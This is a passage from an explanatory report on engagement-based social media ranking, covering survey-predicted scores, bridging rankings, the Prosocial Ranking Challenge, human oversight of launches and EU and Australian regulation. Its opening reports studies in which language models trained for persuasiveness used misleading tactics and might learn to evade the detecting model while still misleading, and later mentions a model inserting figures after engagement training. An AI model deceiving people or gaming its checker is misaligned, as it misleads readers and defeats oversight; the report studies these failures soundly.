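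- **Recognising fabrications:** Extra training made the model almost perfect at spotting fabricated claims, but it used about as many forbidden tactics as before.
- **A penalty for each forbidden tactic:** This cut the use of such tactics by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one.

With the penalty, persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter. When training rewarded persuasiveness alone, it had improved by about 75% in the smaller model and more than doubled in the larger one. Combining the penalty with instructions and honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, worked best. This cut forbidden tactics by 72% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger one, while persuasiveness rose by 31% and 49% respectively.

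These figures may be too favourable, because the same model played the juror, applied the penalties and counted the forbidden tactics at the end. The prosecutor could have learnt to avoid wording that this model detects while still misleading people in other ways. Statements are also much easier to check in a courtroom with a fixed list of evidence than on a social media feed, where a true statement may come from a source the checker has never seen.

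Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, instead control a model's wording as it writes. One scoring model makes words typical of clickbait less likely, and another makes words with a chosen kind of appeal more likely. An editor can adjust the strength of each. The aim is to allow headlines that, for example, leave out some detail but keep the main fact.

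The training data show how hard that line is to draw. To create examples of clickbait, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini exaggerate Reuters headlines. It once turned an expected delay into a "shocking delay", although they had told it to add no new facts. Both scoring models learnt from these artificial examples, not from readers' clicks or checks against the articles. They can make a headline sound more restrained, but it can still give the wrong lead level.

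## Tests of feeds ranked by something else

Wei and colleagues changed what a model wrote by adding a penalty to its reward. A platform can change its feed in much the same way, by adding a term to each post's score that isn't a predicted reaction:

score = engagement score + w × (something else).

Someone still has to choose the weight w, and every post the feed might show needs a value for the "something else". Companies and researchers have mainly tried these four measures.

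| Added term | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| Survey answer | A model predicts what each user would say about the post if asked |
| Quality rating | Paid raters, fixed rules or a trained model give the post one rating for all viewers |
| Bridging score | The post appeals to people who usually disagree, or its style tends to ease division |
| Value score | A language model judges which values or attitudes the post expresses |

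Few tests drop engagement altogether. Even the academic experiments on X and Facebook mostly rearrange posts that the platform's own ranking has already selected.

### Predicting survey answers

Meta now ranks Reels partly by its survey of how well videos match viewers' interests. It converts the answers from a 1 to 5 scale to yes or no, and trains a small model to predict them for every user and video. The model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions, so it partly learns which combinations of likely reactions go with a yes. Videos that the model predicts are likely to get a yes receive a modest boost in the final score, and those it predicts are unlikely to get one move down.

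The new model classified 71.5% of videos correctly, compared with 59.5% for Meta's earlier rules. It found 66.1% of all the matches, but only 63.2% of the videos it marked as matches were correct, so more than a third did not interest the viewer. These figures imply that users said yes to about 39% of videos. Predicting "no" every time would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, which is less often than the new model but slightly more often than the earlier rules, so those rules were a weak baseline.

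Meta then tried the model in a live test with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. This is evidence that engagement and stated interest can rise together. But the ratings seem to come from the same survey used to train the model, so they don't independently confirm that people were better off. Meta's summary also gives no margins of error.

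In *Retentive Relevance*, a paper by Meta staff, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They compared this question with two others: whether a video matched the user's interests, and whether it was worth the user's time. A model that predicted whether users would come back the next day improved in accuracy from 78% to 83% when it included the answers about returning. Adding answers to the other two questions made no significant difference.

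The researchers trained a model to estimate p, the probability of a favourable answer, and adjusted each post's score as follows:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score alone.

If β were 0.5, a post with a p of 0.18 would lose 0.1. The researchers chose the upper threshold so that about 80% of the boosted posts would get a favourable answer. They accepted more mistakes at the lower threshold, where about 40% of the demoted posts would have got a favourable answer.

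In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large. Complaints changed more, with reported content falling by 1.36% and use of the "not interested" button by 2.6%. TikTok had similar results with a survey model designed to limit bad experiences. After the model launched, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, according to *USM* (2024).

Bakhshi and colleagues present their question as a way to align feeds with users' long-term interests, but they judged it by how well it predicted whether people would return, which is the company's goal. Someone trying to spend fewer evenings on the app could truthfully answer "very likely" about a video they wish they could resist.

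### Who answers the survey

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes questionnaire answers as sparse but high-quality, because they directly reflect a user's "true satisfaction". This overstates their quality, partly because the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

Suppose a platform asks 500 frequent and 500 occasional users about a video. Among the frequent users, 4% answer, and 80% of those like it. Among the occasional users, 1% answer, and 40% of those like it. The platform gets 25 answers, of which 18 (72%) are favourable. If it counts each occasional user's answer four times to make up for their lower response rate, the favourable share falls to 60%.

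Bakhshi and colleagues correct in this way for age, region, activity and time since joining. The correction works only for differences the platform has recorded. If the occasional users who answer are more contented than those who don't, 60% is still too high, and nobody can tell from the weights.

Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms found the same model, trained on survey answers, performed differently on topics such as cats and politics. Its predictions could therefore be much more reliable for one of the regional newspaper's posts than for another, such as the dog clip and the report on lead in the water, and the platform may need to collect extra answers about civic news.

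Companies also choose the survey question. Workshop participants described trying out wordings until the answers correlated with quality measures they already had, and noted that an innocuous question could then justify a more controversial change. According to former Facebook employees, the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A survey question chosen for that reason can't independently support those measures, but it can still be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

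### What young adults say they want

People may also give answers that sound respectable or favour their own side. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't react to them significantly more.

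The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded the four people who didn't have it. They also defined the gap loosely. A participant had a gap if they reacted to a low-quality post but gave that kind of post no more than one coin. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so a participant who gave one coin had not clearly rejected that kind of post.

The interviews are more informative. Each participant built a feed from 15 posts for an imaginary person of about their own age: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with the same posts ordered by total engagement. Participants put more trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds resembled the engagement order less than randomly ordered feeds did. Most preferred their own version, and one called the engagement-ranked feed a "war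 zone".

The participants' feeds also mixed political sides about as much as the engagement-ranked one did. In contrast, the timeline that Milli and colleagues rebuilt from users' answers lost many tweets by political opponents. A likely reason for the difference is that Kim and colleagues' participants were choosing for someone else while an interviewer listened. Kim and colleagues used imaginary readers to reduce the pressure on participants to give respectable answers about themselves, but it's also easier to recommend a balanced feed to someone else than to choose one for oneself. The study is therefore weak evidence that users would choose opposing views for their own feeds.

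Four participants produced feeds close to an engagement-ranked one. Two did so on purpose, thinking as a company would. The other two wanted educational, trustworthy posts but didn't know which sources were reliable. A resident who wants accurate news about the water could pick the wrong post for the same reason.

### Rating the post instead of asking the user

Quality ratings avoid that problem by leaving the judgement to someone else. Their effect on engagement can change direction over time. Facebook removed many of its quality terms for a random group of users, and Cunningham and colleagues report that these users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. A company that judged either change by a two-week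 test would have misjudged its own interests.

Users lose the protection of these ratings when their feeds are chronological. When Facebook and Instagram put users on such feeds in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

Bridging scores rely on agreement between people who usually disagree. X uses this principle in Community Notes, where users write corrections to posts and X favours notes that people with different views rate as helpful. A feed can apply it by ranking each post by the lower of two groups' ratings. Suppose Democrats would give one post 5 out of 5 and Republicans would give it 1, while both would give another post 3. Both posts average 3, but their lower ratings are 1 and 3, so the second ranks higher. An internal Facebook study in 2020 provided some support for the idea, reporting that comments with reactions from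 a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those with reactions from one side.

Approval from both sides doesn't make a post true, though. A comforting rumour that the estate's water is safe could please everyone.

Language models can score posts for attitudes that reactions don't record, but people don't always agree on what a post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people rate 5,211 posts from X for 19 values. Raters agreed that a post saying not all disabilities are visible expressed concern for others and didn't express tradition, but they were divided over whether it expressed humility. Agreement between people's ratings was low overall, and agreement between their ratings and those of an off-the-shelf GPT model was even lower.

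Epstein and colleagues then adapted a model to each person, using a few of that person's own ratings. It predicted the person's other ratings better than other people's ratings did, with a 66% higher rank correlation. This could work well for someone who wants more humility in their own feed. A platform that promotes humility for everyone would still have to decide whose judgement of a post to use.

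### Moving hostile posts on X

Partisan hostility is easier to recognise than humility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to check political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, opposition to cooperation between parties and support for partisan violence. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. In earlier tests, the model agreed with trained raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

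In July and August 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their ranked feed as it loaded. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed. At the start, about one post in ten was hostile. The first group then saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its comparison group, and the second saw 23% more than its own.

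Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those shown fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those shown more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The intervals only just exclude zero, but the two experiments support each other because the effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted.

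The effects were surprisingly similar in size, given that one change in exposure was about four times as large as the other. This could be chance, or the inserted posts may have had more effect because they matched the participant's own politics. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much warmer people become for each hostile post removed.

People shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, by 5 and 4 points out of 100. By the final survey there was no detectable difference in emotions. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers the researchers hoped for.

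In the 2024 version of the paper, time on X, sessions, likes and reposts didn't change significantly. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, while the comparison group liked 4.96%. A real fall of that size, about a sixth, would matter to X, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from chance. Participants' feeds also had to contain at least 5% political posts, so the results may not apply to people who see less politics.

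### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 American users to the platforms' ordinary rankings or to one of five alternatives. The control group was about twice as large as each of the others. The organisers chose two of the alternatives, both based on bridging style, and the other three won a competition judged by academics.

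| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarization index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradict political stereotypes | Not significant |
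| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 standard deviations |

Challenging Stereotypes could include a post reporting that Texas was producing more solar energy than California. Diverse Approval used the lower of two ratings, as in the bridging example, but both ratings were guesses by GPT-4o-mini rather than ratings from actual Democrats and Republicans.

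Across all five rankings, the index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a shift of about one percentile point for someone in the middle of the group. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average rise of 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the narrowing equals about two and a half years of change. The experiment didn't test whether the effect would last once the ordinary feed returned.

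They also describe it as similar to the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, but that experiment measured only warmth towards the other party. In the Challenge, part of the 1.5 points came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, so warmth towards opponents rose by less than 1.5 points.

### What changed besides polarization

Active use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X. Stray and colleagues take the rise on X as evidence that a feed can be better for society without being worse for business, at least on some platforms. X plausibly had room to improve, since its published formula doesn't simply maximise viewing time. But extra time in a desktop browser isn't the same as extra revenue, and Diverse Approval reduced time on X.

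People's reported experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of questions about meaningful connections, learning something useful, being negatively affected, and seeing content that was bad for the world. Two rankings accounted for most of the decline, Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). The researchers suggest that news can be depressing, that posts contradicting one's views can be unpleasant, and that posts from strangers may have displaced ones people valued.

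Add News had the largest effect on polarization and the worst effect on experience. It also didn't improve people's knowledge of the news, which was its main purpose. Whether it is a better feed depends on the goal. There is a stronger case that Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is better, because it reduced polarization without a significant decline in reported experiences.

Well-being, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence didn't change significantly. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. These results fit what platforms have found in their own tests. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as polarization and well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

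### How far to trust the result

The headline figure combines results from five different feeds. Stray and colleagues committed to this pooling before the experiment began, so they could not choose the most flattering combination afterwards. Pooling also gave them enough people to detect a very small effect. But the combined figure shows only whether feeds designed by researchers help on average, whereas a platform would adopt a particular feed.

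All five estimates were in the direction of less polarization, but only two were individually significant. This doesn't show that those two rankings work better than the rest. For instance, the two rankings based on bridging style weren't statistically distinguishable from each other, so it is uncertain whether also demoting toxic posts helps.

The researchers had also registered ten main outcomes. If the rankings affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% test about 40% of the time. Three passed, which is more than chance would usually produce, but the polarization result is weaker evidence than a single planned test at the same level would be.

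Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 completed the final survey. Leaving out those who quit in the first week doesn't bias the comparison, because nobody's feed changed until at least 14 days after they joined. Later, people with altered feeds were about as likely to answer the surveys as those in the control group. The comparison is therefore probably fair, but the participants were unusual. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people to recruit them, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned that way.

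The extension worked only in a desktop browser, so participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. Their phones still showed the ordinary feed, which probably made the effects on attitudes smaller. The time figures also left out phone use, so someone who moved from a laptop to a phone would appear to be using the platform less.

Many people were also treated for less than six months. The rankings that added or replaced posts didn't start on Facebook until late October, about a week before the pre-election survey. By the final survey in January, they had been running there for less than three months.

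Google's research group Jigsaw helped fund the study. Jigsaw staff built the classifiers that supplied the scores for both rankings based on bridging style, and are among the paper's authors. That gives them an interest in the result for Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, although the paper declares no competing interests. The advance registration limits how much that interest could affect the analysis, and Add News had a similar effect without Jigsaw's classifiers. A repeat by a team with no connection to Jigsaw would still be valuable.

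### Could creators game the new scores?

All these substitutes are proxies, and some would be easy to exploit. Stray and colleagues planned to reward nuance but dropped that score because it mostly tracked comment length. On a live platform, creators would have learnt to pad their posts. The researchers also dropped scores for profanity and flirtation because they penalised too many constructive comments.

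Diverse Approval has a similar weakness, because it relies on GPT-4o-mini's guesses about what Republicans and Democrats would value, and nobody systematically checked those guesses. A campaign could score fifty drafts with the same model and publish the best one, whether or not it appealed to any real opponents. Actual reactions from both sides are harder to fake, but a group could run accounts that pretend to belong to the other side. According to Cunningham and colleagues, users already report and block posts strategically to push them down, and some platforms respond by limiting the influence of such signals or scoring each user's trustworthiness.

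Random surveys are harder for creators to manipulate, because the platform chooses who answers and a creator can't send fans to vote. The weak point is the model that predicts everyone else's answers. Meta's model relies partly on predicted engagement, so a creator who attracts the right mix of likes and shares might raise the predicted answer without pleasing anyone more. Creators could also get the answer the platform rewards without providing what the question is meant to measure. For example, if the platform rewards videos that make people say they will return, creators could use cliffhangers.

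Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, propose a "discourse score" that would reward credible sources and constructive argument, along with badges for good participation. To detect manipulation, they suggest combining users' reputations with searches for unusual patterns of activity and for networks of accounts acting together. They haven't tested these ideas. A visible score would show users what the platform values, including users who want to game it.

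### What a platform-wide trial would add

During the field experiments, creators kept writing for the ordinary ranking. If a platform changed the feed for everyone, creators would have a reason to adapt, and the new ranking would also appear on phones. Stray and colleagues expect such a change to reduce polarisation further, because less polarised users would share less polarising material and creators would write more constructively. That could happen, but Facebook also expected better conversations when it began rewarding comments in 2018, and publishers told it that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts.

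To find out, a platform could switch whole countries or language groups instead of individual users, and compare them with similar ones that kept the old feed. Local publishers would then have most of their audience on one ranking. The results would be less precise, because with only a few dozen countries, an election or scandal in one could easily hide an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. The trial would therefore be better at detecting changes in what publishers produce than small changes in attitudes. It would also need to run for a year or more, since the people in Facebook's test without quality terms were more active after a month but less active after two years.

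The platform would have to measure the posts separately from the score that ranks them. If bridging scores rise across a country after the switch, human raters who don't know the scores could compare posts from before and after. If they also find the later posts fairer to opponents, publishers have probably improved their work. If they find no difference, publishers have probably learnt what raises the score.

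## What human oversight can correct, and where it fails

If raters found that publishers had merely learnt what raises a bridging score, someone would still need the authority to change the ranking. People can also step in before a platform adopts a change or a publisher sends out a post, and they can act through their own user settings or the law.

### Choosing the goal and the weights

The people who set a platform's goal and ranking weights have the most influence because their choices affect every post. YouTube's decision to stop ranking by clicks is one example. X's bait labels are a narrower correction, aimed at posts in which users beg for replies.

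A test can inform the choice of a weight but can't settle it. Suppose a platform adds predicted survey answers to its ranking score. At a weight of 1, engagement falls by 0.2% and the share of users who call their feed worth their time rises from 60% to 63%. At a weight of 2, engagement is 1% below its original level and the share is 64%. Raising the weight to 1 looks worthwhile. Whether to raise it to 2 depends on how much engagement the company will give up for one more satisfied user in a hundred.

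According to Anna Stepanov, Facebook ruled out wider limits on predicted reshares if they would materially reduce engagement. Under that rule, no reduction in false content, however large, could have justified a material loss of engagement.

### Guardrail metrics

A platform can use a guardrail metric to block a change that raises engagement but harms something else, but only if the test can detect the harm. Suppose the guardrail is the share of users who call their feed worth their time, and 5,000 people answer in each of two groups. If about 60% say yes, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. A real fall of 1 point would fail to reach statistical significance about five times in six, so a platform that blocks only significant falls would usually adopt the change. A smaller survey would miss the fall even more often.

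A stricter rule requires the results to rule out a fall of more than 1 point. The platform would then need about 38,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of passing a harmless change. That is a lot to collect for every change, so a company will be tempted to use a guardrail it can measure more easily, such as reports or time spent, which are themselves engagement signals.

Small losses can also add up. Twenty changes that each lower the share by half a point, within the limit, would take it from 60% to 50%. Adding more guardrails doesn't solve this and creates false alarms. With 20 independent guardrails and the usual 5% threshold, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. Reviewers who see an alarm at most launches may get used to explaining them away.

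### Launch review

At a launch review, staff look at a change's test results and decide whether to adopt it. They can also read the posts that the change moved up the feed, which may reveal a problem that no metric measures. Facebook's staff noticed the problems with emoji reactions and reshares well before the company fixed them. It was harder to get the company, which judged its teams by engagement, to act.

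The best evidence on reviewers' incentives comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned some factories to a different system. A central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned them to factories, and other inspectors rechecked some readings. Under this system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

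The experiment changed several things at once, and a ranking review takes more judgement than a reading from a chimney. Still, the experiment supports the simple precaution of not giving the person who can block a launch a bonus for the engagement it brings.

### Long-term holdouts

A long-term holdout is a group of users that the platform keeps on an old system for months or years. Comparing them with everyone else measures the combined effect of many small changes, which separate tests can miss. The comparison can also reveal slow effects, such as the eventual drop in activity among Facebook users whose feeds lacked quality terms.

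Withholding a change from some users to measure its effect can put them at risk when the change is a protection. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, describes an internal TikTok review of the account of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. In their last two weeks, the teenager viewed more than 7,500 videos, 73% of them with themes of sadness or personal struggle. TikTok had changed its recommender to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld the change from about 10% of users for comparison. The teenager was in that group, and according to the review, the protection "did not take effect on this user by design".

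*TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the holdout group included 15 million people in the United States and was meant to measure engagement. The review can't establish that the change would have prevented the death. But TikTok could have answered most questions about engagement with far fewer people. If the time people spend has a standard deviation equal to its average, a holdout of about 80,000 has an 80% chance of detecting a 1% change. With 15 million, a company could detect a change of less than 0.1%, but that extra precision is more useful for finance than for safety.

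A New York lawsuit also alleges that TikTok measured engagement and advertising revenue while giving some children and teenagers safety features that didn't work. TikTok disputes this, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026).

Some safety features don't work, and the company needs comparison groups to find out which. A reasonable policy would keep these groups small, leave out children, set an end date, and let someone outside the product team stop the test. It would also measure the harm that the feature is supposed to prevent. No trial has compared these proposals with current practice.

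### Approving posts before they go out

A publisher can't change the platform's ranking, but it can reject a planning tool's suggestions. Human review works best for errors that a person can find within a single post. For example, an editor who checks a post against its article could catch an altered death toll like the one in El and Zou's experiment.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much, makes such checks less reliable. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. Editors do a different job, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but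 the draft on the screen may influence even an experienced editor's approval.

Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave people a task resembling baggage screening. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. After training on readers' comments, El and Zou's Qwen model added numbers to about one post in twenty. Someone checking its work would find no added numbers in the other nineteen and might well start to skim.

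Workload makes skimming more likely. An editor who spends two minutes on each of 50 posts a day needs an hour and 40 minutes. If a tool offers five versions of each post, checking them all takes more than eight hours. Publishers could reserve the full check for posts that contain figures, accusations or health advice. They could also test editors by planting errors in drafts, as airport security tests screeners with fake images of weapons. If an editor catches 14 of 20 such drafts, the publisher can roughly estimate what share of real errors get through. It would need to remove the six missed drafts before publication.

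Checking posts one at a time, even perfectly, can't correct the choice of topics. The regional newspaper's editor may approve 30 accurate, harmless rescue clips in a month and never notice that the tool has stopped suggesting reports on the lead in the estate's water. To catch this, someone has to compare the whole month's posts with what the newspaper is for.

### One month at the food bank

The food bank from the earlier examples publishes about ten posts every four weeks. Its figures here are invented again.

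Before the month starts, staff write down that its main purpose is to recruit volunteers for weekday shifts. They also agree on three criteria for a good post: every figure matches the food bank's records, readers know what to do next, and anyone featured has agreed to appear and would probably think the post fair. Each post scores 0 to 2 points on each criterion. Writing this down first makes it harder to decide afterwards that the food bank had always wanted whatever got the most likes.

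The planning tool drafts 14 posts and staff write another six. Two people rate all 20 separately, without seeing past likes, predicted engagement or who wrote each draft. At five minutes a draft, this takes a combined 200 minutes. Where their scores differ widely, they discuss the draft and perhaps rewrite the criterion. Some disagreement will remain, as it did when Epstein and colleagues asked people which values posts expressed.

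The volunteer coordinator, whose work isn't judged by likes, can veto any of the tool's drafts. The coordinator sends one back for correction because it gives the number of families the food bank fed last winter as 2,000, when the records show 2,000 parcels for 740 families. Another draft puts a photograph of a crying mother above the words "nowhere left to turn". It might raise a lot of money, but the coordinator asks two people who have used the food bank what they think of it, then rejects it as demeaning.

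Seven of the ten posts cover the tool's usual topics, and the other three give a plain account of what a shift involves, a topic the tool has never tried. The staff learn more from three posts on one new topic than from one post on each of three. They assign the time slots at random so that a good topic doesn't make an ordinary hour look better than it is. New volunteers are asked on the sign-up form which post brought them.

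| Topic | Posts | People reached | Likes | Volunteer sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about volunteers | 4 | 4,000 | 160 | 2 |
| Appeals for money | 3 | 3,000 | 60 | 0 |
| What a shift involves | 3 | 2,400 | 36 | 6 |

A tool that learns from likes would drop the posts about shifts, which had the lowest engagement rate (1.5%, compared with 4% for the stories). But those posts brought in three times as many volunteers as the stories. If the food bank had used those three places for more stories, it could have expected about 60 more likes and perhaps one new volunteer.

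Eight sign-ups are still very few. If both topics recruited equally well, the shift posts would get at least six of the eight about 4% of the time. This result justifies running the shift posts again next month, but not yet rebuilding the whole plan around them. The food bank should also judge the appeals by donations and, because a sign-up is a proxy too, check later how many new volunteers turned up. None of these figures measures whether hungry people learnt when to come, so staff ask newcomers at the door how they heard about the food bank.

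The support for each step varies.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Criteria before results | A proposal, modelled on experiments that register their outcomes in advance |
| Ratings without engagement figures | Indirect evidence from the radiologists, whom visible suggestions misled |
| Veto | A proposal; Wei and colleagues' penalties reduced misleading tactics when training a model, but involved no human reviewers |
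| Places for untested topics | The mathematics of exploration; the benefit for a small account is unknown |
| Sign-ups and answers compared with likes | Good evidence that engagement can diverge from other goals, but none that this comparison improves a charity's results |

### What users can change

Meta has given users more direct ways to correct its guesses about them. Instagram's Your Algorithm shows people an editable list of topics that the system has inferred from their activity. It began as a test in Reels in October 2025, then reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). In October, Facebook began to let people describe what they want in their own words (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone taps "Interested"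 or "Not interested", and says that recommendations then change in real time.

These tools address a weakness of learning from behaviour. A resident who keeps watching rescue clips can add local news to the list without clicking on reports that the feed isn't showing. But choosing a topic doesn't control how posts treat it. The teaser about lead in the water and the post giving the lead level and the affected streets have the same topic, so a request for more local news could bring either. A plain-language request for "clear, accurate local news" might help, if Facebook's models can recognise such posts.

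There is little evidence on how many people use such controls. Meta has acknowledged that its "Show More/Show Less" buttons produce far less data than ordinary reactions. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample of active X users, 24% were using the chronological feed before the experiment, so a simple setting can attract a substantial minority. Editing a list of topics takes more effort and has to compete with the feed for the user's attention.

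A control may also do less than its label suggests. In *Does This Button Work?*, a Mozilla Foundation report, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) studied 22,722 people who had installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting YouTube videos. The button sent YouTube one of the site's own types of negative feedback for some participants and nothing for a comparison group. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented only 11%. The participants were volunteers, and a model judged which later videos resembled the rejected ones, but the comparison group makes this much better evidence than users' complaints.

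The effect may fade as well. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports the European Commission's finding that tapping "not interested" on TikTok stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. This is probably because a tap is a single piece of evidence, and someone who keeps watching similar videos supplies hundreds of pieces against it. On Meta's Threads, requests to the feed are designed to expire, as the title of PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* indicates. Three days suits a fan avoiding news about a television series better than someone trying to stay away from videos about dieting.

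### Enforcement in the European Union

Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the serious risks their services create, including through their recommenders, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. The platforms also need an independent audit every year, but each chooses and pays its own auditor, the same arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

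The European Commission first treated ranking as one part of a wider problem. In February 2026, it issued preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July, it made similar findings about Instagram and Facebook (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

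On 6 November the European Commission challenged engagement-based ranking itself. Officials told journalists that, to their knowledge, no regulator had done this before. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, TikTok recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even content about sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the system treats repeated viewing of potentially triggering videos as a positive sign of interest.

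The investigators chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and used internal documents. They were concerned about the sequence of videos, because one that is harmless alone might do damage as the five-hundredth of its kind. A moderator who checks one video at a time can't find that problem, just as the newspaper's editor can't find a missing topic by approving clips.

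The findings are preliminary. TikTok disputes them and can challenge the evidence. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which protects the tests from Goodhart's law but prevents outside researchers from checking whether they are sound.

As a remedy, the Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of on signals such as viewing time. It has also proposed a KIDS Act that would bar platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a platform could add a survey answer with a weight so small that it never changed the order of two posts, and claim to comply. A useful rule would have to require testing the resulting feed as well as the list of inputs.

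Regulators act more slowly than platforms change their systems. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) recounts that the TikTok proceedings began in 2024 and that the first findings on addictive design came two years later. X changed its published weights several times between August and December 2026. The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for transparency failures. heise online suggests that X may have published its code partly in response to this pressure. If so, the law has helped outsiders see how a feed works, but there is not yet evidence that it can improve one.

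### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia's Parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate. The Act requires companies to reduce foreseeable harm and lets the government require platforms to offer users a choice of default feed. *My feed, My Way*, from the Prime Minister of Australia, describes a notification that would let new and existing users choose between personalised recommendations and posts from the friends and creators they follow.

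The default feed matters most. Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts, but if an app always opens on recommendations, users have to switch every time. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that Australia's plan determines which accounts fill the feed but not the order of their posts. A platform might therefore comply while still ranking posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement. The minister has not yet made the detailed rules, and the government has announced a 12-month transition.

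The September description also leaves open what happens to people who ignore the notification. Most experts would have preferred to make recommendations opt-in, according to Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. People who did nothing would then see posts from the accounts they follow. Since many users never change a setting, the choice of default could affect far more people than the wording of the notification does.

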